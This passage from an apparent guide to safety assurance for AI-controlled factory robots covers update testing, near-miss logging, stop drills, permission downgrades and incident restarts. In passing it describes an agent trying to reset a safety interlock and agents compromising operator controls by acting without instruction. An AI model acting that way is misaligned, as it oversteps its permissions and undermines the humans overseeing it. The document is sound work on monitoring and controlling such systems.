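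One side wants to test only what an update is likely to affect. An opinion article in Automation World, *The Future Of Physical AI Will Be Built On Trust*, argues that manufacturers needn't treat every update as a new product if the safety evidence remains relevant. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes an impact analysis for each safety-relevant change. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while a change in the robot's body, physical authority or core behaviour may mean re-evaluating the whole system. The best argument for this approach is that slow approval leaves known faults in service. Cruise, for example, corrected the pullover fault in its driverless cars with a software update.

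The case for full reassessment is that changing one behaviour of a neural network can change others. In 2015, engineers at Google described this general problem with machine-learning systems as "changing anything changes everything". Training a model to recognise a new part adjusts weights that it also uses for other decisions, so it may react differently to a half-open guard. An impact analysis works only if engineers can tell which behaviour an update affects, which they often can for ordinary code but not for millions of weights. On this view, a factory should freeze the model and accept perhaps two new versions a year, running the full set of tests on each.

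This second argument is convincing for the model's decisions but not for the rest of the machine, since new weights do not lengthen the brakes' stopping distance. The factory should therefore repeat every trial that depends on the model's choices, including those that seem unrelated to the update, and keep the earlier results for hardware that works independently of the model. It should also compare how often the safety functions intervene before and after the update, since the risk of an accident rises with the frequency of interventions, as in the reactor example.

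One compromise is to agree in advance on how changes will be made and tested. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them, then make those changes without a new application. The Machinery Regulation leaves some room for a similar approach, since a change the manufacturer planned isn't a substantial modification. But a plan as vague as "we will improve the model" doesn't give enough detail to assess.

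Developers can also let a new version make plans in the background while the old one controls the robot. This exposes obvious errors at no risk, but it can't show what would have happened if the robot had followed the new plan. The next step is to install the new version on one robot out of 20.

A trial on one robot detects common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose the old version breaks a limit in 0.1% of trips, or 4.4 times a month on average, and the factory rejects any update that breaks it nine or more times in a month. The factory will wrongly reject an equally good update about 4% of the time, and will accept one that doubles the violation rate about half the time. Faults that cause one injury in a million trips are far too rare for such a trial to detect.

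If a fix is urgent, the factory can withdraw the affected permission while it tests the update. A robot that sometimes misjudges a half-open guard can still carry parts to the press and leave the loading to a technician.

### Recording near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have injured somebody but didn't. The factory needs a measurable definition, such as a person coming within the protective distance while the robot is still moving above 0.3 m/s. Otherwise, each shift will decide for itself what is worth reporting.

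*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends also recording unsafe successes, unexpected stops, repeated retries, abnormal contacts, human corrections and failed recoveries. Each record should state the model and hardware versions, the task, what the agent proposed, what the machine did, who authorised it and who intervened. Recording what the agent proposed matters because a blocked command to reset the interlock does not show up in the robot's movements, but is the clearest warning that the agent is trying to do something it is not permitted to do.

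The factory has to compare the number of near misses with the amount of work, because six in 4,400 trips is half the rate of six in 2,200. A drop in reported near misses can also be a bad sign. If the scanner logged 12 and workers reported only two, the workers have probably stopped reporting them, perhaps because each report takes an hour of paperwork.

The Machinery Regulation will require machines to keep evidence of changes to their software and configuration. The log of interventions and safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. These records are meant to show authorities that the machine conforms, so a factory that wants to learn from near misses will need to keep broader records.

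### Rehearsing stops and takeovers

Drills find faults that normal work doesn't reveal. Suppose an emergency-stop circuit develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. If staff test it once a year, a fault goes undetected for six months on average, so the circuit is not working 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

In a stop drill, staff repeat the earlier stopping tests on the now worn floor, including cutting the network and withdrawing the agent's access. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to enable users to test safety functions, where applicable, and to supply the special equipment they need. A buyer can therefore ask for the test procedure before signing.

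Takeover drills can work like the unannounced trials described earlier, with the robot already parked in a safe place. Staff also need to practise releasing the brakes and pushing a disabled robot clear of an exit by hand, so that they don't have to look for the brake lever during a fire. This practice is easy to forget in a factory where the robots usually move themselves.

A failed drill should have the same consequences as a failure during normal operation. If the stopping distance in a drill is 20 centimetres too long, the permitted speed must come down that day, even though nobody was in danger.

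### Lowering a permission and restarting after an incident

The factory should decide in advance what lowers a permission grade, because a supervisor who is behind on an order will tend to find reasons to delay lowering it. After an injury or a forbidden action, the press robot should immediately lose permission for the task involved. If a drill fails, a monitor is missing or near misses rise without explanation, the factory should move the action to a stricter row of the permission table.

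Any operator should be able to lower a grade immediately, without justifying it first, but raising it again requires new evidence. Lowering a grade will sometimes stop production unnecessarily, so managers should count false alarms without punishing the people who raised them.

Authority to restart should depend on what happened:

| Event | Who may let the robot continue | Condition |
|---|---|---|
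| Protective stop for a person in the aisle | The robot itself | The scanner has shown an empty aisle for several seconds |
| Emergency stop | A trained operator at the machine | The operator has checked the whole danger area |
| Near miss or unexplained stop | The shift supervisor and a safety engineer together | They have saved the logs, and have either found the cause or lowered the permission |
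| Injury or forbidden action | A named safety manager outside production | Staff have found the cause, tested the correction and updated the assurance case |

After a serious incident, staff should make the machine safe and help anyone who is hurt, then preserve the evidence before anyone restarts a computer. A restart can erase the planner's working memory and the queue of commands, which may be the only record of what the machine was about to do. Investigators should also look for causes beyond the part that failed last. If a robot hits a worker because its scanner was dirty, one cause may be that someone cut the cleaning schedule to save time.

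A worn brake may affect only one robot, but all 20 share the same planner, so an error in the model can recur on any robot that meets the same conditions. The whole fleet should therefore lose the permission involved until investigators know which kind of fault occurred.

American advice on AI incidents follows a similar order. On October 16, 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA, operators should preserve the model and its environment for investigation, and check that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. Training or evaluation should resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

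The practices cover agents that compromise their operator's controls by taking significant actions without instruction. That would include a robot that reset an interlock unprompted, but not one that dropped a part on someone. The checks before a restart also work well in a factory, with checks of brakes, scanners and interlocks added.

Approval by senior leaders carries over less well, because a plant manager is usually responsible for output as well as safety. The safety manager in the table should therefore be able to refuse a restart, and the plant manager should not be able to overrule the refusal.
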